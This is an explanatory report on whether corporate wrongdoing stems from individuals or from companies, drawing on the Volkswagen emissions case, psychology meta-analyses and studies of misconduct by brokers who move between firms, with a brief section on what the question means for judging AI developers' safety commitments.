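# Bad apples versus bad barrels: does corporate wrongdoing follow people or stay with companies?

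## What the two explanations claim and how they can be told apart

Researchers have long disagreed about whether corporate wrongdoing is caused by particular people, the "bad apples", or by the company that employs them, the "bad barrel". The answer determines what a regulator, an investor or a customer should expect after a company dismisses the people it holds responsible. If those people were the cause, the wrongdoing stops when they leave and may resume at their next employer, but if the company was the cause, their successors will probably repeat it.

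Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart from a single case. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to regulators that hidden software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. On 8 October Michael Horn, head of its American subsidiary, testified under oath before a U.S. House committee. Representative Joe Barton asked him whether headquarters in Germany had decided to install the software. Horn replied that it "was not a corporate decision" and that, to his knowledge, no board meeting had authorised it; "a couple of software engineers" had put the software in, "for whatever reasons". He stressed that the investigation had barely begun. When Barton asked whether senior managers could really have known nothing for years, Horn agreed that it was very hard to believe. The committee's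 chairman noted press reports from that morning in which Volkswagen's new chief executive also spoke of only a few people.

Fifteen months later the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) gives a much wider account than Horn's. A grand jury indicted six executives and employees, one of whom had sat on the management board of the Volkswagen brand. According to the prosecutors, management had made selling "clean diesel" cars in America a strategic goal, but the engineers, who started work in 2006, found that they could not build an engine that both met the new limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. They cheated for nearly ten years, until outside road tests exposed them. The scheme continued under a new head of engine development. Jens Hadler, who held the post until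 March 2011, allegedly approved the software, and Heinz-Jakob Neusser, who held it from that October, allegedly encouraged engineers to keep hiding it.

That handover is imperfect evidence against the company, because Richard Dorenkamp, whose team developed the engine, kept his post from 2003 to 2013. The courts have not settled the question either, because a verdict establishes who committed a fraud, not whether someone else in the same job, with the same target to meet, would have done it too. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that a German court convicted four former Volkswagen executives of fraud in May 2025, giving two of them prison terms and two suspended sentences. According to heise online's *Emissions fraud*, the defendants accused one another and, above all, the former chief executive Martin Winterkorn, and saw themselves as scapegoats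 for a failure of management.

### The two explanations

Misconduct means that people in a company break a law, a rule or a binding promise. According to the bad-apple explanation, misconduct comes from lasting traits of particular people, so it would follow them to a new employer. According to the bad-barrel explanation, it comes from a company's culture, incentives and controls, so it would continue there even after the people were replaced.

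Both phrases come from the proverb that one rotten apple spoils the barrel, a warning that bad conduct spreads. Companies that speak of "a few bad apples" usually mean the opposite, that the rest of the company is sound. The pair became standard in research on organizations after Linda Treviño and Stuart Youngblood used it in the title of a 1990 experiment on ethical decisions at work. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño's *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010) later added "bad cases" for the features of the particular decision a person faces.

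When a scandal breaks, the people offering each explanation have an interest in it. The business psychologist Adrian Furnham, writing for the British management institute CMI (2018), observes that organizations favour the bad-apple explanation because blaming a few people hired or promoted by mistake is easier than admitting a fault in the culture. Pinto, Leana and Pil, in their theoretical paper *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals?* (2008), write that senior managers often deny all knowledge at first, then try to scapegoat the members directly involved, and that companies often arrange their structures to shield those at the top from blame. But individuals accused of wrongdoing have an equally good reason to blame the company, as the Volkswagen defendants did. Furnham thinks the bad barrel is usually the better explanation, though he gives no figures to support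 this.

Few researchers hold either view in its pure form. Pinto and colleagues expect corruption mostly where a certain kind of person meets a certain kind of situation. Researchers still disagree about how much of a company's misconduct would leave with its leaders.

### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when one factor changes and another stays the same. Three such changes help separate the effects of people from those of companies. A fourth comparison, across companies, introduces another possible cause, industry pressure. This is competition or weak rules that push every company in an industry the same way, whoever runs it.

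| Situation | Bad apples | Bad barrel | Industry pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader with a record of misconduct moves to a new company | Misconduct rises at the new company and falls at the old one | The leader's conduct comes to match that of the new company | Little changes if the new company is in the same industry |
| A leader leaves and the company stays | Misconduct falls, unless the successor has the same traits | Misconduct continues under the successor | Misconduct continues, and at competitors too |
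| Incentives change and the people stay | The same people offend about as often as before | Misconduct rises or falls with the incentives | Little changes until competition or the rules change |
| Many companies under different leaders commit the same breach | Unlikely: each company would need its own bad apples | Unlikely, unless the companies happen to share the same faults | Expected |

Real cases seldom fit a row neatly, and the first row is an example. Researchers naturally look to movers, people they can observe at two or more employers. They then use statistics to separate a person effect (the part of a misconduct rate that stays with a person across employers) from a company effect (the part that stays with a company across the people who work there). But companies choose whom they hire. A board that wants flattering accounts may look for a finance chief with a reputation for producing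 them, and if the accounts then turn out to be misleading, both the board and the newcomer contributed.

Departures raise a different difficulty, because other changes usually accompany them after a scandal. Volkswagen's plea agreement brought three years' probation and an independent monitor, and a civil settlement brought governance reforms and road tests of its cars. If the cheating stopped after that, nobody could say how much the departures had contributed. Misconduct that continues after a leader departs may also be partly that leader's work, since someone who has spent years choosing the staff and setting the targets can leave a culture behind. This matters most for founders, whose lasting mark on a company's culture researchers call a founding imprint.

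The comparison comes closest to an experiment when a company changes its incentives but keeps the same staff. If misconduct jumps after a new bonus scheme, the staff's characters cannot have changed overnight. But the jump might come entirely from a few people who were ready to cheat once it paid, so a company can have a large effect on misconduct that comes mainly through its worst employees.

### When a whole industry cheats

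A real example of the fourth row involves the same kind of device that Volkswagen later used. The U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) names seven companies, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, that together held 95 percent of the American market for heavy-duty diesel engines. The government alleged that all seven had sold engines with software that kept nitrogen oxides within the limit during the official 20-minute test but let them rise to as much as three times the limit on the highway. The companies had sold an estimated 1.3 million such engines. In the previous three years, General Motors, Honda and Ford had also settled charges over devices that defeated emission controls.

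It would be a strange coincidence if seven companies had independently hired dishonest engineers or developed rotten cultures. A simpler account is that a short, fixed test gave them all the same temptation, and that any maker whose engines stayed within the limit on the road had to compete with makers whose engines did not. Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work for a similar point, that once an industry's norms allow illegal acts, a single company puts itself at a great disadvantage by abstaining. One of their examples is the American folding-carton industry, where a crowded and mature market drove many companies to fix prices. They quote a convicted executive whose defence was that his ethics were no worse than those of his company or his industry.

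*Bad Apples, Bad Barrels and Bad Cellars* (2016), a study of misconduct in the professions by Muzio, Falconbridge and colleagues, extends the apples-and-barrels metaphor beyond the single organization. *More than just 'bad apples'*, an article from MDDUS, a British body that defends doctors, describes research that uses "bad cellars" to mean environmental causes. The same research divides bad barrels into workplaces that corrupt people by example and workplaces that wear them down with stress.

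Proving that every company in an industry committed the same breach is much harder than suspecting it. In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the diesel claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and the Peugeot-Citroën group, according to *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling* (Vimal, 2026). The American engine makers accused in 1998 settled before any trial. Their case is also limited as evidence because they held 95 percent of the market, which left hardly any honest competitors to compare them with. Such a comparison would show whether a company's leaders or culture could have kept it from joining in the wrongdoing.

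### Corruption for oneself and corruption for the company

"Misconduct" includes both a cashier stealing from the till and a board fixing prices, and there is no good reason to expect the two to have the same cause. Pinto and colleagues distinguish such cases by who mainly benefits and whether the offenders have to work together.

In what they call an organization of corrupt individuals, a significant share of the members act corruptly for their own benefit, usually at the organization's expense, by stealing, taking bribes or padding their expenses. These members need not conspire or even know about one another. The corruption builds from the bottom up until it is common enough to characterize the whole organization, as in their example of a police department where taking money has become routine. In a corrupt organization, by contrast, a group acts corruptly together for the organization's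 benefit, and the victims are outsiders such as customers, competitors or the public. This kind of corruption usually starts at the top, and one small group is enough to carry it out. The group's members may earn bonuses from it, as long as the company is the main and direct beneficiary. Volkswagen's emissions software is an example of this second type.

The distinction between the two types is separate from the one between bad apples and bad barrels. When many employees steal for themselves, the company may have hired too many thieves, but the cause may also be lax controls or a pay cut that staff resent. Pinto and colleagues make a bad-barrel argument about such companies, which is that if a company fires everyone involved, the corruption will probably return unless the company also corrects the internal processes that let it spread.

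The distinction matters because the same condition may make one type more likely and the other less likely. Pinto and colleagues propose that tying pay closely to business results encourages corruption on the company's behalf, while a weak link between individual performance and pay encourages corruption against it. They expect scarce resources and strong competition to increase corruption for the company but reduce corruption against it, because managers then watch spending more closely. They expect strong industry norms to increase corruption for the company and have no effect on corruption against it. People low in conscientiousness are more likely to steal from an employer, whereas a person who breaks the law for the company may be a conscientious "good soldier" who believes that loyalty requires it. Screening out job applicants who are likely to steal could therefore let in people who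 would falsify test results for the company.

The paper tests none of these propositions, but they give a reason to be careful when applying evidence from one setting to another. Four studies of an old theory, that people learn crime from those they associate with, found no conclusive support for it. Pinto and colleagues suggest this may be because a theory about how individuals influence one another suits theft better than price fixing. Counting offences by staff can also make a corrupt company look clean, because the company may police its employees' expenses strictly while its top managers deceive a regulator. Pinto and colleagues call this combination "hypocritically corrupt".

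### Why people and companies are hard to separate

Selection, the tendency of companies to hire and keep people who already fit, complicates every comparison between people and companies. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described the process in 1987. AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* explains that people apply to places that suit them, companies hire applicants who resemble the existing staff, and those who do not fit leave, so the workforce grows more alike over time.

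Suppose one insurance seller pays its agents only by commission and another pays them a salary. Agents who enjoy a hard sell apply to the first. Its managers, who rose the same way, hire applicants who remind them of themselves, and agents who are uncomfortable with the hard sell quit within a year. Ten years later, the commission firm has far more complaints per agent. Comparing complaint rates cannot show whether the agents or the pay caused the difference, because the pay also attracted agents who like a hard sell. Following agents who move to the salaried firm helps only partly, because those who move may already have tired of the hard sell. Complaints against them would then have fallen anyway, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the drop to the new employer.

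Records of misconduct include only what someone detected. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars rigged to pass emissions tests for about five years before a university team published the road tests that led to its exposure. A rise in recorded offences under a new leader can therefore mean that people are behaving worse or that someone has started looking.

### What depends on the answer for AI developers

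Companies that build advanced AI systems make public safety commitments about testing, disclosure, security or conditions for release. Many of these commitments are voluntary, and breaking one counts as misconduct only if it is binding, but outsiders still have to judge whether a developer will keep its word. Some of the leading developers have a founder as chief executive, and founders can retire, lose their posts or leave to start a competitor.

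If the bad-apple explanation is right, a developer's record of kept and broken promises largely reflects its leaders. A regulator could use it to predict little about the company under a new chief executive, but a good deal about the old chief executive's next company. If the bad-barrel explanation is right, the record still applies to the developer after its leaders change, and a new chief executive is no reason to disregard it. If competition pushes all developers toward the same behavior, replacing one leader or avoiding one company would achieve little, and the remedy would have to be rules that bind every competitor.

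A developer that skipped a promised test to release a model before a competitor would be acting for the company's benefit, like the engine makers and unlike the thief at the till. Studies of companies that falsify accounts or deceive regulators are therefore a better guide to such a developer's conduct than studies of employees who enrich themselves.

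## What experiments, surveys and meta-analyses show

Psychologists can compare people and situations in ways that nobody investigating Volkswagen could. They can put many people in the same situation and see who cheats, or change the situation for a random half of them and see whether that half cheats more. This work shows that both explanations are partly right. People's traits predict how they behave in identical circumstances, and changing the circumstances changes how otherwise similar people behave. It is harder to tell how much each contributes, and the figures that seem to measure this are easy to misread.

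### An experiment on traits and rewards together

*Bad Apples in Bad Barrels* (Treviño and Youngblood, 1990), the experiment that made the two phrases standard, tested both explanations on the same participants. To study how ethically people decide, it used an in-basket exercise, in which each participant plays a manager and decides how to handle a pile of letters and memos. One group learned that someone else had been rewarded, another learned that someone else had been punished, and a control group learned of neither. Psychologists call this vicarious reward and punishment because the person who learns of it gains and loses nothing.

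The researchers also measured two traits. Cognitive moral development is how people reason about right and wrong, ranked in stages from avoiding punishment and serving their own interests at the lowest to applying universal principles at the highest. Locus of control is whether people believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions (internal) or on luck and other people (external). The researchers measured outcome expectancies as well, which are the consequences participants expected from their decisions.

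Treviño and Youngblood traced how these factors led to decisions using path analysis, which separates a factor's direct link to an outcome from any link that runs through something else. Moral development influenced decisions directly. Locus of control did so both directly and by changing what participants expected to happen. Vicarious reward influenced decisions only by changing those expectations, and the researchers found no direct effect of punishment either.

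The rewards did affect behavior, but indirectly, by changing what people expected. A bonus or a dismissal influences the colleagues who hear about it in the same way, so the trait's direct effect doesn't show that bad apples matter more than bad barrels. The exercise also favored the trait, because participants brought moral habits formed over a lifetime but knew their "company" only from documents. An employee who has watched for ten years whom the company promotes has much firmer expectations than anyone can get from a memo.

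*Bad apples in bad barrels revisited*, a 2006 follow-up with managers, again found that information about the reward system changed what people expected. How those expectations affected decisions depended on the manager's moral development, so two managers with the same belief about what the company rewards could decide differently. The result therefore can't be divided neatly between the person and the company.

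### Thirty years of studies combined

A single experiment's result may depend on the particular exercise it used, so Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño combined more than 30 years of research in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*. The 136 samples included 43,914 people, some of them employees and some university students. The paper examines unethical choice, which covers both what people said they would do and what they did. For each factor, the researchers averaged the correlations that earlier studies had found between it and unethical choice, then corrected the average for imprecise measurement, which makes raw correlations too small. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two things do not rise or fall together.

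*Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019) lists the main results. It is an evidence review for the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources. The last column of the table below converts each correlation into a count, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. A factor unrelated to unethical choice would have a count of 50.

| Factor | Type | Correlation with unethical choice | Of 100 people above the median on this factor, number above the median for unethical choice |
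|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Person | 0.27 | 59 |
| Higher moral development | Person | −0.16 | 45 |
| External locus of control | Person | 0.13 | 54 |
| Agreement among peers that the act is wrong | Moral issue | −0.34 | 39 |
| Egoistic climate | Organization | 0.14 | 54 |
| Benevolent climate | Organization | −0.29 | 41 |
| Principled climate | Organization | −0.31 | 40 |

Machiavellianism is a cynical readiness to manipulate other people. Of every 100 people who score above the median on it, about 59 would also be above the median for unethical choice, compared with about 41 of every 100 who score below. A company that hired only from the lower-scoring half would have somewhat fewer offenders but would still have many. Machiavellianism statistically accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in unethical choice (the square of the correlation), and locus of control for less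 than 2 percent.

People who believed that moral rules depend on the situation made unethical choices more often, and people strongly concerned about avoiding harm to others made them less often. Dissatisfied employees also made more unethical choices. The researchers counted job satisfaction as a feature of the person, although a bad employer can make employees dissatisfied.

The "bad cases" of the title are the features of the moral issue. People were less willing to act unethically when the harm was serious, likely and immediate, when the victims were close to them, and when others agreed that the act was wrong. Few of these restraints apply to a rigged emissions test, because the harm is spread thinly over strangers and may take years to appear.

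An organization's climate is its members' shared beliefs about how they ought to behave. In an egoistic climate people look after themselves, in a benevolent one they consider others, and in a principled one they follow rules. According to Barends and colleagues, the meta-analysis also found that having a code of conduct did very little to discourage unethical choices, whereas enforcing it had a moderate effect.

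Companies find it difficult to enforce rules against valuable employees. In an experiment by Bellizzi and Hasty (2003), described by Barends and colleagues, sales managers judged invented cases of misconduct. They treated top sellers more leniently than poor ones, even when the top seller had a history of unethical practice. Neither a training programme on equal treatment nor a company policy that prescribed the punishment reduced the leniency.

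Factors that each predict unethical choice may overlap, so Kish-Gephart and colleagues also used structural equation modelling, which estimates what each factor adds while holding others constant. Some apparent causes then had less effect. Age and sex made little difference, and a company's ethical culture (the systems it uses to control conduct) added nothing once the model included its climate and its enforcement of codes. The researchers concluded that unethical choice has many causes and called for studies that examine different sets of causes at the same time, as a direct comparison of people and organizations would need to do.

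They then compared studies of intentions with studies of actual behavior. Several factors correlated more strongly with behavior than with intentions. This is surprising, because a person who fills in a personality questionnaire and then says what he would do in an invented case can keep his answers consistent, which should strengthen the correlations with intentions. The researchers proposed that people sometimes act on an "ethical impulse", without much thought, as well as using an "ethical calculus" to weigh a decision.

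This result partly answers the complaint that researchers study only hypothetical choices, since studies of what people say they would do may understate the real relationships. It is less useful for explaining the corporate misconduct this report covers. An impulse may explain why someone cheats on a laboratory task, but the emissions cheating at Volkswagen went on for nearly ten years, so the people involved had plenty of time to calculate.

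### What later reviews added

Unlike survey correlations, experiments can establish what causes what, because they assign people to situations at random. Bellé and Cantarelli (2017), whose results Barends and colleagues summarise, pooled 137 experiments from 73 publications and measured each effect as the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals differ.

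Monitoring had one of the largest effects. Across 19 experiments, it reduced unethical behavior by 0.84 standard deviations, so a typical unmonitored participant behaved worse than about 80 percent of the monitored ones. Social influences, such as seeing other people cheat, increased unethical behavior by 0.48 standard deviations across 33 experiments. Moral reminders, such as showing people a code of ethics, reduced it by 0.43 standard deviations across 15 experiments. This is consistent with the earlier result on codes, since a code may restrain people who have just read it even if its mere existence does not.

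These results strongly support the bad-barrel explanation, but the way reviewers classify them tends to hide how strong that support is. Barends and colleagues treat greed and egocentrism as bad-apple factors and write of "greedy and egocentric individuals". But the experimenters mostly created the greed themselves, by offering people money, prompting them to think about it, or giving them worse terms than their peers. They created egocentrism with competition and conflicts of interest. A company's bonus scheme can do all of these things to anyone who works there, so employers can learn at least as much about pay as about character from these findings.

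The CIPD review as a whole drew on 14 meta-analyses and 21 single studies. It concluded that no single factor explains unethical behavior and that there are "no 'silver bullets'" for preventing it. Two of its selection rules limit its relevance to the dispute. It sought studies with medium or large effects, so it is a poor guide to how often a supposed cause has no effect. It also set out to exclude studies of corruption and criminal behavior, the acts regulators and prosecutors care about most.

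The review includes evidence on industry pressure, although its division into apples, cases and barrels has no separate category for it. Desmet and colleagues (2015) asked 120 supervisors in the Netherlands how severely they would discipline an employee who had broken the rules. The supervisors chose milder punishments when the market was highly competitive and the offence had profited the company. The researchers found a similar pattern among 100 Dutch students. This greater tolerance of wrongdoing is one way in which industry pressure could create a lax culture inside a company.

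Much of the later research is about counterproductive work behavior, which includes theft, sabotage, skipping work and aggression toward colleagues. O'Boyle and colleagues (2012), whose meta-analysis of 245 samples Barends and colleagues also cover, found that this behavior correlated at 0.43 with narcissism, 0.25 with Machiavellianism and only 0.07 with psychopathy. But most such acts harm the employer, so the findings may not apply to misconduct on its behalf.

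Harun and Taib (2026), in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, combined 20 results from 12 studies of 6,892 people in China, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia, Iran and the United States. They found that employees with unethical leaders were moderately more likely to break ethical rules for the company's benefit. An earlier meta-analysis by Luan and colleagues covered 27 possible causes of such behavior but had few studies for each, so the new estimate is better supported. It is still uncertain because results differed widely between studies and some checks suggested that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Another check, however, gave no reason to adjust the estimate.

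"Unethical leadership" in these studies includes exploiting, bullying and dominating subordinates. This differs from ordering them to deceive a regulator, which even a considerate manager can do. The survey answers may also inflate the relationship. A meta-analysis of 134 samples by Bedi and colleagues, reported by Barends and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.61 between employees' ratings of their leaders' ethics and the employees' own ethical behavior, about twice the figure for any climate in the 2010 research. When the same employee rates both the boss and himself, a good or bad mood alone can make the two ratings more similar.

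Better surveys would also not settle whether leaders count as apples or as part of the barrel. Barends and colleagues treat leadership as part of the barrel, which is right for a junior employee, because the boss's conduct is a fact about the workplace. But for a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, the same conduct belongs to a person who can leave. Evidence that bad leaders lead employees into misconduct is therefore compatible with both explanations.

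### Who stays under an unethical leader

A leader can also change a company by changing who is willing to work there. *How Bad Apples Promote Bad Barrels* (Cialdini, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two experiments. Group members had either an ethical or an unethical leader and then chose whether to stay. Those with an unethical leader were more likely to leave. Participants then did a task in which they could cheat their group, and those who had chosen to stay with the unethical leader cheated more often than those who had chosen to leave.

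Stayers and leavers had seen the same unethical leader, so that exposure alone cannot explain why the stayers cheated more. The simpler explanation is that people comfortable with dishonesty found the group easier to tolerate, which Cialdini and colleagues call selective attrition. They found a similar pattern in a survey that questioned people twice, where psychological distress accounted for the wish to leave.

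If the same thing happens in companies, dismissing an unethical leader leaves behind a workforce that the leader's conduct has filtered. Misconduct might then continue under the successor and appear to come from the company's culture, when it actually comes from the traits of the people who remained. This selection may also explain part of the correlation between climate and misconduct.

It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to real companies. Leaving a group in an experiment is easy, whereas an employee may have a mortgage and no other job offer, so honest people probably leave real companies more slowly. The survey measured intentions to leave, which many people never act on. Participants in the experiments cheated their own group, so the results may apply more to theft and padded expenses than to lying to outsiders to benefit the group.

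### Why the correlations do not settle which matters more

It is tempting to rank the factors in the table and conclude that a principled climate, at −0.31, matters slightly more than Machiavellianism, at 0.27. The difference is tiny in practical terms (40 people in 100 are above the median for unethical choice instead of 41, once both factors run in the protective direction). Even a large difference would not prove the point, because a correlation depends on how much a factor varies among the people in the study as well as on how strongly it affects them. In the simplest case, where the causes are unrelated to one another,

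correlation = effect per unit × spread of the factor ÷ spread of the outcome.

Suppose one extra point of greed and one extra point of sales pressure each add one point to a person's misconduct score. If the people in a sample differ twice as much in greed as in sales pressure, the correlation for greed will be twice as large, although both have the same effect per point. In a sample from companies with similar staff and very different sales targets, the correlation for sales pressure could be the larger one. A researcher who studies a single company where everyone has the same bonus scheme will find no correlation between the scheme and misconduct, even if the scheme causes all of it.

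Experiments have this problem too. Monitoring had a large effect partly because experimenters compared people who were being watched with people who had little reason to fear getting caught. The difference is much smaller for a company choosing between two and three audits a year.

Researchers also usually measure a company's climate by asking employees about it. Two people at neighbouring desks can describe different climates, and someone who cheats has a motive to say that everybody does. Part of the table's apparent organizational effect may therefore come from the individuals who answered the questions. Similarly, part of an apparent effect of individual traits can come from the organization, as happens with job satisfaction.

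Traits and settings may also work only in combination. Belschak, Den Hartog and De Hoogh (2018), in *Angels and Demons*, surveyed 159 pairs of leaders and followers about conduct such as helping colleagues, hiding knowledge from them and manipulating their emotions. Machiavellian employees behaved differently depending on how ethical their leader was. If a trait leads to misconduct only under a certain kind of leader, removing either the trait or the leader prevents the misconduct, so there is no useful answer to which contributed more.

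Statistical models can address some of these problems. *Bad Apples or Bad Barrels* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and O'Boyle, 2010) proposed models with separate levels for individuals, work groups and organizations, so researchers can see whether misconduct varies mainly between colleagues or between workplaces. Fitting these models requires data from many people in each of many organizations, which laboratory experiments cannot provide.

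Laboratory studies also can't recruit many chief executives. Of the experiments that Bellé and Cantarelli pooled, 77 percent used students, and one of the few studies of managers in the CIPD review had 63 participants, all middle managers taking a business degree. Personal traits could affect executives' behavior more or less than they affect these participants' behavior. Executives have fewer people watching them and can change the incentives that constrain everyone else, which leaves more room for their own traits to influence what they do, but they also face pressure from investors and competitors that students do not.

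The most important gap for a regulator or an investor is that these studies do not follow employees from one company to the next. To find out whether a Machiavellian employee who cheats at one company would also cheat at a stricter one, researchers need records of the same person in both jobs. Financial regulators keep such records for stockbrokers.

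## Brokers and their supervisors followed from firm to firm

Anyone who sells securities to the American public must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its public database, BrokerCheck, lists each broker's past employers in the industry, along with customer disputes, regulatory penalties, criminal cases and dismissals that followed allegations. More than half of brokers work for at least two firms, so researchers can check whether a broker who cheats customers at one firm also cheats them at the next.

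These records support both explanations. Some of the risk of misconduct follows individual brokers and their branch supervisors from firm to firm, but some firms also have persistently higher rates of misconduct than others. Several researchers have concluded that people matter at least twice as much as firms. That ratio is much less certain than it appears, because misconduct is rare and the method tends to attribute bad luck to a person's character.

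### How movers separate people from companies

The method comes from labour economics. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis introduced it in 1999 to find out how much of a high wage is due to the worker and how much to the employer. Applied to misconduct, the model is

yᵢⱼₜ = θᵢ + ψⱼ + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where y is the recorded misconduct of person i, who works at company j in year t. The model treats the person effect, θᵢ (theta), and the company effect, ψⱼ (psi), as constant over time. The term βx covers measured circumstances that change over time, such as experience, with β standing for how much each one matters. The error, ε, is everything else, including luck. Economists call this a two-way model because it estimates the effects of people and companies together.

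*Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020), a study of branch supervisors, gives a small example with two firms and three supervisors. The supervisors' names are added here. Ann works only at firm A and Ben only at firm B, while Cara moves from A to B. The rates are the percentage of employees at each supervisor's branch who commit misconduct in a year, adjusted for measured circumstances.

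| Supervisor and firm | Misconduct rate | Company effect | Person effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cara at A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cara at B | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ben at B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Cara's rate rose by 0.25 points when she moved. Under the model's assumption that Cara herself did not change, the increase must come from firm B, so B's company effect is 0.25 if A's is zero. Ben's raw rate of 0.50 is close to Ann's 0.60, but subtracting B's effect leaves him with a person effect of 0.25, far below Ann's, which remains 0.60.

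Without Cara, a researcher could not tell whether Ann is a worse supervisor than Ben or A is a worse firm than B, because either could explain the difference between Ann's and Ben's rates. Movers can also link firms indirectly. If one person moves from A to B and another from B to C, a researcher can compare A with C. But the method cannot compare two firms if no chain of movers connects them.

The answer also depends on Cara having stayed the same, but she may have changed, as did the insurance agents who moved because they were tired of the hard sell.

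To summarise a whole sample, researchers compute variance shares. A variance share is the fraction of the differences in an outcome credited to one source:

person share = Cov(y, θ) ÷ Var(y)

company share = Cov(y, ψ) ÷ Var(y)

The variance, Var(y), measures how widely misconduct rates differ. The covariance, Cov(y, θ), measures how much those rates rise and fall with the person effects. In the example, the supervisors account for 87 percent of the variation and the firms for the remaining 13 percent.

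That perfect fit is a bad sign, because the model has four adjustable numbers (three person effects and the difference between the firms) and only four rates to explain, so it would have fitted any four rates. Even with random rates, the same calculation would on average have attributed two-thirds of the variation to the supervisors and one-third to the firms, simply because there are more supervisors than firms. Real samples are much larger but have a milder form of the same problem.

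### How much misconduct brokers take with them

Assadi's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Empirical Investigation of the Causes and Effects of Misconduct*, applied the two-way model to brokers' records from 1974 to 2013. It defined misconduct as a customer's win in arbitration, a settlement with a customer, or a regulator's penalty.

Assadi drew two samples. The all-brokers sample contained 4,810 people drawn at random from the 1.3 million who had ever registered, and they had worked at 1,996 firms. A random draw can leave firms with few movers in common, but here movers linked 1,739 of the firms into a single network. The active-brokers sample contained 4,854 people who were working in May 2013, chosen so that each had colleagues in the sample. Including colleagues improved the links between firms, but sampling only active brokers left out anyone who had already been forced out of the industry because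 of misconduct.

In the all-brokers sample, person effects explained 12.6 percent of the variation in misconduct and firm effects explained 6.7 percent. In the active-brokers sample, they explained 8.9 and 2.2 percent. Across several definitions of misconduct, Assadi found that persistent differences between brokers explained two to five times as much of the variation as persistent differences between firms. Assadi concluded that misconduct arises more from bad apples than from bad barrels.

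These are shares of all variation, of which 81 percent is unexplained in the all-brokers sample and 89 percent in the active-brokers sample. Some of the unexplained variation is luck, such as which customers lost money and complained. Some may also be due to the firms. The model uses a single fixed effect for each firm over up to forty years, so if a firm adopted an aggressive commission scheme in 1995 and dropped it in 2005, much of the scheme's influence would be counted as unexplained.

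A more serious difficulty is that misconduct is rare. Only 0.7 percent of the yearly records in the all-brokers sample include any, or about 360 records across nearly 2,000 firms. A broker with a single complaint in a short career gets a high person effect, whether the complaint reflects a lasting trait or one unlucky investment.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If misconduct struck brokers purely at random, a group of effects would still receive a variance share of about

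number of effects ÷ number of observations.

The all-brokers sample has 4,810 person effects and 51,395 yearly records, so brokers would appear to explain about 9.4 percent of the variation by chance alone. The table compares Assadi's results with what chance would produce.

| | All-brokers sample | Active-brokers sample |
|---|---|---|
| Person effects, as estimated | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Person effects, expected from chance | 9.4% | 7.7% |
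| Company effects, as estimated | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Company effects, expected from chance | 3.5% | 2.5% |

After subtracting the variation expected from chance, brokers and firms each account for about 3 percent of the variation in the all-brokers sample. In the active-brokers sample, brokers account for about 1 percent and firms for none. When Assadi counted only cases that customers won in arbitration, the estimates for the all-brokers sample were 9.4 percent for brokers and 3.9 percent for firms, almost exactly what chance would produce.

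The calculation is crude because it assumes that every broker has the same risk every year. Assadi's own statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them. But the finding that brokers matter two to five times as much as firms may arise largely because the samples contain two to three times as many brokers as firms.

Assadi also estimated match effects, the part of a misconduct rate that appears only when a particular person works at a particular company. For example, a broker might behave well under close supervision and badly at a firm that leaves him alone. Match effects explained a further 12 to 20 percent of the variation, more than either brokers or firms did.

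Chance inflates this figure too. The all-brokers sample contains 10,840 broker-firm pairings, and giving each its own effect would raise the explained share by about 8 percentage points even if the pairings made no difference. Related complaints could raise it further. If a broker sells one bad product to several customers who complain in successive years, the complaints may all fall within a single job and look like a bad match between broker and firm. Even with match effects included, the model left between 62 and 81 percent of the variation unexplained.

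### Repeat offenders and the firms that hire them

Researchers can avoid estimating thousands of separate effects by asking whether brokers with a misconduct record offend more often than colleagues without one. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) did this for all 1.2 million people registered with FINRA at any time between 2005 and 2015. In an average year, 0.6 percent of them had new misconduct recorded.

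Brokers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average broker to have new misconduct recorded in a given year. Among registered brokers who had offended, 27 percent had done so more than once. Egan and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been about 2 percent if misconduct were random.

Bad firms could produce this pattern without any bad apples, since a broker who stays at a firm that pushes unsuitable products will keep getting complaints. Egan and colleagues therefore compared brokers at the same firm, in the same county, in the same year, who share local regulators and much the same customers. Without this restriction, a past record raised the yearly probability of new misconduct by 2.40 percentage points. Among colleagues, the increase was still 1.90 points. The gap shrank by only about a fifth, so differences between firms or places cannot account for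 most of it.

This is better evidence for the bad-apple explanation than Assadi's variance shares, because it does not depend on a separate estimate for every broker. But colleagues at the same firm can have very different jobs, and some registered people never deal with the public and so have little opportunity to cheat anyone. When Egan and colleagues accounted for brokers' productivity and quality ratings, the gap fell to 1.4 points, still more than twice the average yearly rate.

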